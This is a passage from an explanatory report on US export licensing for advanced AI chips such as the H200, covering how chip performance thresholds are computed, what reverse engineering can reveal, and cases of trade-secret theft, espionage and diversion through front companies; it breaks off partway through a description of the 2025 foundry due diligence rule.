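# Espionage and technology-transfer risk in AI chip export licensing

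## What does an AI chip export license control, and what could leak?

An export license is a government's permission to send a stated item to a stated recipient for a stated use, usually with conditions. The United States requires one for shipments of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and a number of other countries. Officials want to keep the chips out of foreign weapons and surveillance programs. They also worry that a lawful buyer may resell the chips, study them, rent out their computing power or fail to guard the AI models stored on them. The first of these rules dates from October 2022, and two administrations have since tightened, suspended and rewritten them. Specialists still disagree about whether license conditions can contain such losses at all.

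### Chips and clusters

An AI chip is a processor that specializes in the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, which is multiplying numbers and adding up the products, with many of these operations done in parallel. A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by repeatedly adjusting the weights. They later run it, a step called inference, by processing each user's request with the same weights.

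Much of the licensing debate concerns the H200, a chip that the American chip designer Nvidia released in 2024. It has one piece of silicon for the arithmetic and six stacks of fast memory. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others), manufactures the silicon for Nvidia.

A single H200 has little strategic value, because developers train and run large models on clusters of networked chips. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published by IFP, a think tank that opposes such sales, reports that in June 2025 the AI developer xAI's Colossus cluster held 150,000 H100s (the H200's predecessor), 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s. IFP estimates that a Chinese developer could match a training cluster of Nvidia's more advanced B300s by using more H200s, for about 50 percent more money. A regulator therefore has to consider the number of chips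 exported as well as the quality of each. Smuggling is harder to police because the standard H200 server holds only eight chips, and a cluster can be built up from many small consignments.

### Who issues the license, and when a shipment needs one

Three departments share control of American exports. According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), the State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Commerce Department handles "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules.

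BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) explains that before that year BIS relied on a statute meant for international economic emergencies. The Act's statement of policy in the U.S. Code allows controls only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary. One permitted purpose is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential in ways that harm US national security.

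The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies controlling AI chips by citing China's use of advanced computing in military planning, autonomous systems, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and the surveillance of its citizens. This military motive is hard to separate from a commercial one. Allen and Goldston quote Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, saying in December 2023 that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in chips and AI and would not let it catch up.

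The detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Their core is the Commerce Control List, which assigns a classification number to each type of controlled item. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether a shipment needs a license then depends on where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS can require a license for almost any item if the buyer is on its Entity List of foreign organizations it considers a threat, such as Huawei, or if the item will help build weapons of mass destruction.

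Two features of the law extend it well beyond the American border. Under the U.S. Code, the controls cover the first export, any "reexport" from one foreign country to another, and any transfer within a foreign country, whether or not the person doing it is American. A Malaysian firm that sells its servers to a buyer in Malaysia may therefore need U.S. permission. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also asserts authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Without that rule, its authority over chips made in Taiwan would be weak.

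A license requirement differs from a ban, although in practice the two can be close. Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses an application unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason to grant it, while under case-by-case review it judges each application on its merits. The review policy affects who applies. When BIS moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review for China in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

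The rules are strictest for Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations*, a law firm's guide, also names Afghanistan, Iraq, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela among the embargoed countries. Membership depends on US arms sales policy, not on chips. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed Cambodia in February after the White House lifted its arms embargo on the country. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately, using the phrase "D:5 or Macau" throughout.

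In guidance dated May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a license for advanced chips going to any firm with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. An exporter therefore needs a license to send these chips to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore, just as it would to send them to the parent.

### How the rules measure a chip

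To decide which chips are "advanced", BIS uses a measure of speed called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can in theory perform each second. The formula doubles this number because the industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Datasheets already include that doubling, so a reader can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

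There is one trap. For the H200, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but a footnote in the datasheet from Nvidia (2023) adds the words "with sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero in models that developers have pruned to suit it, and it doubles the headline figure. The regulation excludes it. The correct input is therefore half the advertised number, 1,979 trillion, and the calculation runs:

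1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same result. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion operations with sparsity, or 989.5 trillion without it, and 989.5 × 16 is also 15,832. The results match because halving the bit length doubles this chip's speed.

Since October 2023, the upper tier of 3A090 has covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that. The tier also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density", TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. The density test is meant for small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine into something larger. Part of a lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to stay under the thresholds. IFP puts the H20 at 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 2,368. The H20 still came to require a license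 for export to China, so a low TPP doesn't guarantee that a chip can be exported without one.

TPP is a rough guide to how useful a chip is to an AI developer. IFP points out that it treats operations on short and long numbers as interchangeable, though for many AI tasks they are not. Nvidia's GB300 performs 15,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits and 5,000 trillion at 8 bits. The regulation multiplies each speed by its bit length and uses the higher result, 60,000, which is nearly four times the H200's score. A developer who trains at 8 bits would get only about two and a half times the H200's speed.

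A second gap is that TPP does not measure memory bandwidth. Inference usually depends more on how fast a chip can fetch data than on how fast it can multiply. The H100 and H200 have identical arithmetic performance, but the H200's memory is about 40 percent faster. BIS partly addressed this gap in its January 2026 policy, which sets a ceiling on memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

### Four things that can be lost

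The chips themselves are the most obvious thing that could leak. They are physical goods with a classification number, and a license can state where they must stay. IFP found that past generations of AI chips were used to train leading models for roughly four years, so a stolen or smuggled chip is a large but temporary gain.

Know-how stays useful longer than a shipment of chips. It includes circuit designs, the software that makes a chip usable, and the many process settings a foundry needs to turn a design into a working chip. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for years. Know-how could be worth more to China than any shipment, since China's bottleneck is manufacturing. IFP estimated in December 2025 that Chinese output of AI chips would be only 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026. Stolen documents alone would not remove the manufacturing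 bottleneck, because the same estimate assumes that China also stays cut off from advanced chipmaking machines. The EAR control know-how separately, as "technology" under entry 3E001.

A foreign customer can also use the chips' computing power remotely by renting time in somebody else's data center, which is how most of the world's businesses use AI chips. Remote access poses a problem for export law because a chip that sits lawfully in one country can train a model for a company in another while only data crosses the border. In November 2026, BIS introduced a license requirement aimed at large-scale remote access.

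Finally, the models and data held on the chips could leak. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model, and the copy fits on ordinary storage devices. An intruder or insider could steal a valuable model that an American company has placed in a foreign data center. A foreign buyer could also train its own model on licensed chips and give it to a military user.

Export controls on model weights have loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, controlled certain weights for the first time, under classification 4E091. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and it deleted the classification in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The remaining restriction,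 in the January 2026 policy, is a condition that cloud providers receiving licensed chips must not pass on models trained on them to undisclosed users. This condition covers the buyer's own models but does little to protect an American model stored abroad.

### Espionage, theft, diversion and lawful transfer

Public argument about chip exports tends to run several different acts together, and they call for different remedies.

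In this report, espionage means covertly acquiring secrets for the benefit of a foreign state or a firm it supports, as when an intelligence service pays a chip engineer to photograph circuit layouts. Trade-secret theft means taking confidential business information, whoever benefits. If the engineer copies the layouts to impress a new employer, with no government involved, that is trade-secret theft but not espionage. One act can be both. The difference is who benefits, which is usually harder to establish than the copying itself.

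Diversion is the movement of a lawfully exported item to a recipient, place or use that its authorization does not allow. It need not involve a secret. For example, a trading company might buy servers for a data center in Southeast Asia and forward them to Shenzhen. Nobody would have learned anything confidential, but the move would violate the terms of the export license, or the conditions for exporting the chips without one. IFP notes that attempts to smuggle H100s and H200s into China have already led to US federal prosecutions.

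In lawful technology transfer, companies routinely share the knowledge needed to design, make or use a product. For example, Nvidia has to give TSMC the design data for the H200 so that TSMC can make it. A transfer can happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer on its staff, this counts under the EAR as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country and may require a license.

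Some of the technology transfer that Washington regards as a loss is legal. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model, which startled investors in January 2025, on Nvidia H800 chips. Allen and Goldston note that these chips were unrestricted until October 2023. An earlier DeepSeek model reportedly used A100 chips that the company had stockpiled before the October 2022 controls. Enforcement officers could not have stopped either purchase, and BIS could only change the rules for later ones.

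Licensing is most effective against diversion, because the government has, or could have had, a named exporter, a named recipient and a set of commitments to check. It is less effective against espionage because spies do not apply for licenses. License conditions can require a recipient to secure its facilities and screen its customers, but they bind only those who sought a license.

### The main rules by date

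- **October 7, 2022:** BIS releases the first controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- **October 2023:** BIS rewrites the chip thresholds around TPP and performance density and extends the license requirement to many more countries.
- **January 15, 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide chip licensing and a control on model weights.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, an event that Morrison Foerster link to protests from industry and allies.
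- **January 15, 2026:** BIS moves exports of H200-class chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions.
- **November 19, 2026:** An interim final rule on remote access takes effect and, in Morrison Foerster's summary, also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

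## What can a rival learn from a chip it has bought?

A buyer can cut a chip open, photograph its circuits and measure how it behaves, so one objection to selling chips abroad is that the buyer gets the technology along with the product. The Pentagon's advisers examined a version of this claim in the 1970s, when the rival was the Soviet Union.

### The Bucy report

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, gave the question to a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The task force's findings were published as *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), better known as the Bucy report. Four panels studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, which include chips. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the solid-state panel.

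All four panels concluded that design and manufacturing know-how, "the detail of how to do things", does more for a country's capability than anything else it can import. Nobody can take it back once it is out, and the recipient can build further advances on it. The task force wanted officials to concentrate on three kinds of export: detailed instruction in designing and making things; "keystone" equipment, meaning the one special machine that completes a production line of otherwise ordinary tools; and products that come with extensive guidance on operating, applying or maintaining them. It thought most other commercial sales should go through quickly.

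The task force based its reasoning on a distinction between active and passive transfer. In an active transfer, the supplier teaches the recipient, who asks for specific information, applies it, makes new findings and asks again, usually for several years. In a passive transfer, the supplier hands over only what it already offers to the public, such as a brochure or a finished product. The task force ranked 17 kinds of transfer by effectiveness. Turnkey factories, which a supplier builds and delivers ready to run, came first, followed by licenses with extensive teaching and then joint ventures. Selling products without maintenance and operating data came fourteenth, just above undocumented proposals, commercial literature and trade exhibits. The task force admitted that the ranking was arbitrary, though its four panels had agreed closely on it.

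The panels found that reverse engineering, which means working out from a product how its maker designed and built it, is "rarely an effective technique" for discovering current design and manufacturing technology. A product contains the know-how its maker had when designing it, which may no longer be current. The panels conceded that a purchased product gives a rival some direction by showing which approaches succeeded, so the rival can invest in those.

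Because a rival can learn so little from a product, the task force wanted officials to judge it by its "intrinsic utility", meaning what it enables the user to do, and to give less weight to the buyer's stated purpose. Products with significant military utility would still need to be controlled. The finding on reverse engineering also suited many of the people who made it, since the solid-state panel included staff from Texas Instruments, Intel, Motorola and Fairchild, which all sold chips.

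### What the Soviet Union copied

Soviet engineers spent decades copying American chips and computers. According to The Fab visualizations' *Copy It*, an online history, an exchange student named Boris Malin flew home to Moscow in late 1961 with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits on sale in the United States. The Soviet bloc later adopted the architecture of IBM's System/360 mainframes, announced in 1964, for its own Ryad machines, which could then run IBM's software. The first Ryads appeared in the early 1970s. Soviet factories also produced versions of Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-11 minicomputers and Intel's 8080 microprocessor.

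Soviet copies did not close the gap with the West. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three years or more in internal memory devices and at over ten years in high-performance magnetic storage. Another CIA paper, *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution*, cited a general view among Western experts that Soviet information technology was five to ten years behind, or more. In *The Soviet Lag in High-Tech Defense*, a Fortune article, Gannes (1985) wrote that the Soviet Union was in danger of falling further behind in microelectronics.

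Manufacturing explains much of the delay. According to Time magazine, Carl Hammer, a computer scientist at the American manufacturer Sperry Univac who often visited Soviet installations, thought the Soviet Union nearly equal to the United States in designing and constructing computers. Soviet machines performed badly because the country's industry had not mastered putting large numbers of circuits on a chip, while American engineers were fitting 10,000 to 50,000 components on one. The Bucy task force had misjudged this, believing that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe already had the skilled people and industrial base to absorb whatever the West actively taught them.

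Copying was still valuable to Moscow. *Control of Soviet access to computer technology* (1985), a note in the archive of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, says that the ability to copy each new version of complicated hardware and software exactly "saves enormous time and cost". *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, an openly polemical article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, called reverse engineering the most productive Soviet industry. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* cites Defense Department studies estimating that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could obtain the technology that export controls denied it.

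The lag therefore doesn't prove that copying failed, because the Soviet Union might have been further behind without it. But it does suggest that copying alone can't close the gap, because a copyist can start only when the original is on sale, and by then its designers are working on the successor.

### What a teardown shows

A modern teardown usually begins with X-rays of the sealed package, which in an H200 would show how the processor and memory stacks are laid out and wired. Analysts then remove the casing with acid or heat and strip the silicon layer by layer, photographing each one with an electron microscope. Software stitches the images together and traces the wires, and an engineer can reconstruct a circuit diagram for the parts that seem interesting. A thin slice cut through the chip shows the dimensions and materials of individual transistors. Analysts also run the chip while measuring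 voltages, timing and memory speed. They copy the firmware, the built-in code that starts the hardware, unless encryption prevents it.

From all this, a competitor can learn how the designers divided the silicon between arithmetic and on-chip memory, how many copies of each unit they included, and which generation of manufacturing process the foundry used. That is useful guidance for another chip designer, much as the Bucy task force expected. Copying the whole chip is far harder. An H200 has about 80 billion transistors, at least 1.6 million times the number of components on the chips that Time described. A complete tracing would also lack the designers' source files, which explain what each block is for, and the tests they used to find errors.

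A finished chip also doesn't reveal the foundry's process recipe, which has more than a thousand steps for an advanced chip. A rival may be able to measure a film's thickness and composition, but not the temperature and gas mixture that produced it, or identify the temporary coatings that the foundry applied and washed off. A teardown can't reveal the yield either, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work, because the buyer receives only those that passed. Yield largely determines whether a foundry can make a chip at an acceptable cost.

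Published teardowns of Chinese AI chips have the same strengths and limits. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that dissects chips for clients, opened Huawei's Ascend 910B processor and found silicon from TSMC. TSMC, which said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020, alerted the US government. A year later TechInsights also found TSMC silicon in samples of the newer Ascend 910C, along with older-generation memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The teardowns gave enforcement agencies good evidence of who had made the parts, but they would not have taught anyone how to make them.

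### Why a design is not enough

Huawei had its own chip design, but its product still contained silicon made by TSMC. A design is of little use without a foundry that can build it, and a layout fits only one foundry's process, which determines how close together wires can run and how each transistor behaves. Engineers therefore have to redo much of the physical design before a second foundry can make the chip.

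Even with a perfect tracing of the H200, engineers at a Chinese foundry would have to design a new chip and could use the H200 only as a source of ideas. Nvidia designed the H200 for a TSMC process that uses extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, and it has not been allowed to ship them to China. China's leading foundry, SMIC, has produced 7-nanometer-class chips on older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which adds steps and chances for defects. Features on those chips are larger than the H200's, so a copy would have to be larger too. The H200's main piece of silicon already covers 814 square millimeters, and a standard lithography machine can print at most about 858 in one exposure. Nvidia's older A100, which TSMC made on a 7-nanometer process, fits only 54 billion transistors into 826 square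 millimeters. The engineers would therefore have to split the H200 into several pieces and design new connections between them.

### The AMD firmware report

A recent dispute concerns the code that comes with a chip. On November 19, 2026, Hunterbrook Media published an investigation of AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. The investigation involves IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in March 2025. Phillips (2026), in *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion*, reports Hunterbrook's central allegation that IEIT kept posting software updates with newer AMD firmware, at least six versions since the listing, the latest on October 19, 2026. Hunterbrook Capital, a fund under common control with the publisher, had bet that AMD's share price would fall.

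The code, AGESA, starts up an AMD processor inside a server. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Stock Dives 15% Over Shortseller Report Alleging Export Control Violations*, AMD does not release it to the public, and a server maker has to be doing business with AMD to build it into a product. Hunterbrook also found nearly identical firmware at three other companies: Maginfra in China, Kaytus in Singapore and Aivres in California. The files were 99.94 percent identical, according to China Money Network's *AMD Shares Slide as China Firmware Allegations Put Lisa Su Under Scrutiny* (2026). Kaytus's audited accounts name IEIT as its ultimate holding company. A lawsuit over the ownership of Aivres was settled without a court ruling on who owns it.

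Hunterbrook did not determine whether AMD, a distributor or another partner supplied the firmware to IEIT, or whether any transfer was licensed. It acknowledged that its records alone do not establish a breach of export law. Reuters could not verify the allegations. According to ServerNews' *Акции AMD падают на фоне сообщений о связях компании с Китаем* (2026), a Russian summary of the Reuters story, AMD said that the claims misrepresent its business practices and its relations with partners, and that it complies with US export controls and maintains strict compliance procedures worldwide.

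Hunterbrook's account of the files, if right, describes a continuing supply of AMD's own code, which can be obtained without reverse engineering a chip. The firmware helps IEIT sell and maintain servers with AMD processors, but it gives little help to anyone who wants to manufacture a processor. AGESA runs on AMD's general-purpose processors, not its AI accelerators. In the Bucy report's terms, the updates are closest to the operating and maintenance information that can accompany a product.

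Two older AMD deals are closer to what worried the task force. In one, AMD licensed processor designs to Chinese joint ventures, and it denied improperly transferring critical microprocessor technology (Pressman 2019, *AMD Denies Improperly Giving Sensitive Chip Technology to China*). In the other, AMD sold all but 15 percent of its chip packaging operations to a buyer backed by a Chinese state investment fund. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* notes that the fund provided about three quarters of the money and that the US committee that screens foreign investment did not review the sale. Packaging was then a mature and unglamorous process, but it has since become central to AI chips because it joins the processor to its memory. The buyer got working factories and the people who ran them, which it could not have got by buying chips.

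### Learning by using the chip

The Defense Science Board also observed that a country can learn from large computers without examining their hardware. Simply having the machines gives programmers and technicians training, and gives managers experience of running complex systems. The country can later turn those skills to military work. The task force concluded that safeguards might deter a buyer from misusing the machine but could do nothing about the training.

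A buyer can also learn by using AI chips. Most developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's software platform, which anyone can download, though largely as finished programs without the source code. A team that trains a large model on thousands of chips also learns how to divide the work, keep data moving between chips and recover when one of them fails. DeepSeek's engineers published an example in their December 2024 technical report on the V3 model. They had trained it on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 export controls. To get the most out of those links, they set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication. The report also includes suggestions for the design of future AI hardware, which chip designers in China can read, as can those at Nvidia.

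Experience programming and running the chips is probably worth more to a rival than a picture of the circuits. Skill in running large clusters carries over to other companies' chips, although code written specifically for CUDA has to be adapted. Withholding chips does little to prevent this learning, because a programmer who rents Nvidia chips over a network gets nearly the same practice as one who owns them. Familiarity with CUDA can also help Nvidia, because it gives developers a reason to keep buying Nvidia's products.

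### Copying or computing power?

The risk of copying is only a small part of the case against selling chips such as the H200 to China. A laboratory needs only a handful of chips for a teardown, and Chinese companies have had Nvidia chips for years, through lawful purchases and smuggling. If BIS refused a license for another 50,000 chips, it would protect almost no design secrets, but it would withhold those chips' computing power. The government's justification for the 2022 controls was mostly about computing power, and so is IFP's cost comparison between H200 and B300 clusters.

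The Bucy report therefore only partly supports people who want to sell. It backs their doubt that a sale gives away the technology, but it assesses products by what they enable the user to do, and a large cluster of H200s enables a great deal.

This judgment depends on how advanced Chinese manufacturing is. If China's foundries caught up, detailed knowledge of American designs would become more valuable because they could build chips from it. Until then, the most valuable secrets are foundries' process settings and how their machines work, which a thief can steal even if no chips are exported.

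## How do chip secrets leak when no chip is exported?

Process settings and circuit designs often leak through someone who had permission to see them. An engineer may copy files before changing jobs, or someone at a supplier may ask a former colleague to share them. Hackers sometimes steal the same material. A company can also use a front to order chips from a foundry, and benefit from the foundry's know-how without learning any of it. US export rules cover some of these activities, but the prosecutors in the theft cases below all relied on other laws.

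### Google's AI chip documents

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer to help develop its supercomputing data centers, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. Those data centers run partly on Tensor Processing Units, AI chips that Google designed itself. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). The pages described the chips' architecture, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

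Prosecutors told the jury that the engineer copied the documents into Apple's Notes app and turned them into PDFs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. The 2024 indictment alleged that this helped him avoid immediate detection.

Ding wanted the material for an AI firm he was setting up in China by early 2023. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) describes his pitch at an investor event in Beijing in November 2023. According to the indictment, Google noticed a suspicious upload from China that December. Google later learned of the pitch, searched his network history and found the earlier copying.

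His lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, but in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed out that when he applied to a Shanghai "talent plan", a state program to attract experts, he promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

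On June 29, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit Ding or grant him a new trial but postponed deciding the espionage question, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He later overturned all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but left the theft convictions in place, as The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. Ding still faced up to 10 years in prison on each theft count, with sentencing set for September 1, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

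As the verdict now stands, this is commercial theft. The ruling also shows how hard it is to prove the espionage charge against someone who responds to a state's incentives, because an engineer who applies for a government grant may mainly want the money.

### Suppliers and recruiters

Chip plants depend on outside companies for their machines, and those companies' engineers work alongside the plant's own staff. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged two engineers who still worked at TSMC and a third who had left for the local subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker. They alleged that the third engineer had persuaded former colleagues to give him confidential data on TSMC's 2-nanometer process, then its newest. He allegedly wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines, which carve patterns into the wafer, so that TSMC would choose them for 2-nanometer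 production.

TSMC's monitoring had detected unusual file access, and the company reported it to the authorities. Prosecutors asked for sentences of up to 14 years. In December 2025 they also charged the subsidiary with failing to prevent the theft. Tokyo Electron said in August that it had dismissed the employee and found no evidence that the information had reached third parties.

The alleged motive was commercial, and the alleged beneficiary came from a friendly country. The data would still have been dangerous if an adversary had obtained it, because a teardown cannot recover these settings.

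South Korea's main worry is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. DRAM chips are also stacked to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside an AI processor. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in 2026 that CXMT was not yet mass-producing HBM.

In February 2025, a Seoul trial court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing Samsung's 18-nanometer DRAM process to CXMT. That December, prosecutors charged ten more people, several of them former Samsung employees, over a later generation of memory. They alleged that one researcher copied hundreds of process steps by hand before leaving, so the company's software had no download to detect. They also alleged that CXMT obtained technology from SK Hynix, Samsung's main Korean rival, through a supplier.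 The city government of Hefei helped finance CXMT, so this would be espionage for a state-supported firm if the December charges hold. Korean prosecutors don't have to prove that a foreign state benefited, only that the defendants took protected technology for use abroad.

In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian former employee of the Dutch lithography company ASML to three years in prison for sharing chip technology with a contact in Russia. The case had become public in December 2024, when he was already in custody. Dutch media reported that he was suspected of links to the Russian security service, but he was convicted of breaking sanctions.

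Hiring is a harder problem for ASML. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state-coordinated project in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine with the help of former ASML engineers, some of them working under false names. The prototype had not yet made a working chip. It is normally lawful to hire an engineer whose contract has ended and to use that engineer's general skills. The false names suggest that somebody wanted to hide the recruitment, but they don't establish that anyone took a document.

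### Getting in from outside

Intrusions leave less of a public record than insider cases, because the thieves rarely appear in court. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in November 2023 that hackers had been inside the network of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, from late 2017 to early 2020 and had taken chip designs. NXP found them only after investigators looking into a break-in at an airline noticed traffic to NXP's network. The company said the theft caused no material damage. Security researchers call the group Chimera and link it to China. They had earlier traced attacks on several Taiwanese chip firms to the same group, which targeted source code and chip designs, among other things.

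This is probably state espionage, though the evidence is technical attribution and not a court's finding.

### How the deemed export rule works

A license can matter before any theft, when an American company decides who may see its technology. For example, if a chip design company in Texas offers a job to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen and will enter on a work visa, the company has to work through several questions.

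1. **Is the engineer a "foreign person"?** American citizens, green-card holders and people with refugee or asylum status are not, and the company may share controlled technology with them freely. The engineer in this example is.
2. **Which country counts?** BIS uses the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. If the engineer was born in Shanghai but has since become a Canadian citizen, the release counts as an export to Canada. In 2005 BIS proposed taking country of birth into account, but it withdrew the idea the next year.
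3. **What will the engineer see?** The rule covers controlled technology and source code, but not finished programs. The know-how for powerful processor cores, for example, comes under entry 3E002.
4. **Does the work involve a "release"?** Opening the circuit description on a shared screen is a release, and so is explaining it in a meeting. Merely letting the engineer use a finished chip isn't, unless inspecting it would reveal the technology.
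5. **Does sending the same technology to that country require a license?** For 3E002 and China it does, so the company must apply to BIS and wait. If BIS grants the license, it can limit the projects and files that the engineer may open. For a French citizen, an exception to the license requirement may apply.

When employers petition for common work visas such as the H-1B, they also have to state whether the job requires a deemed export license.

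The newer AI chip controls have fit awkwardly into this system. In October 2023, a year after introducing them, BIS asked for public comments on how they apply to deemed exports, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

The rule has a large exemption for open science. Published information is outside the EAR, and so are the results of "fundamental research", which is research that scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A Chinese doctoral student can therefore work on a new chip architecture at an American university and discuss the results with anyone. The exemption doesn't cover confidential process data that the laboratory borrows from a foundry. It also lapses if a sponsor can forbid publication, although a sponsor may check a draft for its own secrets.

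When the engineer leaves, the employer can close their accounts and collect their laptop, but the engineer still has the knowledge. Sending controlled files to China would be an ordinary export and need its own license. Explaining the same controlled technology from memory to new colleagues in Shanghai may need one too. BIS is unlikely to learn of such a conversation, and if it did, it would have to distinguish controlled technology from the general skill of an experienced designer.

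Citizenship also doesn't reliably predict who will steal secrets. The rule would not stop an American citizen from seeing secrets and selling them, and it delays thousands of foreign engineers who would never steal. It is useful mainly because it makes companies decide who needs access to what.

### How Sophgo's order became Huawei's chips

A customer that a foundry would refuse can still benefit from the foundry's know-how by ordering through a front company. TechInsights found TSMC silicon in Huawei's Ascend 910B, which raised the question of who had ordered it. Reuters reported in October 2024 that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo said it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

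The House Select Committee on the CCP nevertheless describes the matter as settled. It says TSMC made nearly three million of these dies (the pieces of silicon that do the processor's main arithmetic) for Sophgo, which ordered them as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. A 2025 CSIS analysis put the number lower, at more than two million. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, and the committee reports that TSMC has faced a potential penalty of $1 billion.

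The newer Ascend 910C contains two such dies. Even the lower number, three million, would therefore be enough for 1.5 million processors, if Huawei lost none in packaging and could find enough memory. The committee cites an estimate by US officials that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. At that rate, Huawei would need more than seven years to make as many itself.

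Such an order can succeed because a foundry may know little about its customers' chips. The designer sends a layout and states how the chip should be classified. The foundry makes the wafers and may pass them to a separate packaging company chosen by the customer, which cuts the wafers into dies and joins the dies to memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in the preamble to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that contracts can forbid a foundry from analyzing the design file. Even a foundry that does study the file may struggle to work out the chip's speed.

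BIS warned foundries in October 2023 that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needs a license. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order dies below the 50 billion mark and have someone else combine them. For example, a packager could turn two dies of 28 billion transistors each into a 56-billion-transistor processor, and the foundry would see only dies below the mark.

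### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. Under what lawyers call the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, a foundry or packager must presume that a logic chip made on a process of 16 or 14 nanometers or below is an advanced AI chip under 3A090.a and is designed or marketed for data centers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* points out that without the data center presumption, a chip meant for other uses could escape the license requirement. BIS chose process generation and transistor count because manufacturers can check them, but cannot check speed.

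As first written, the rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

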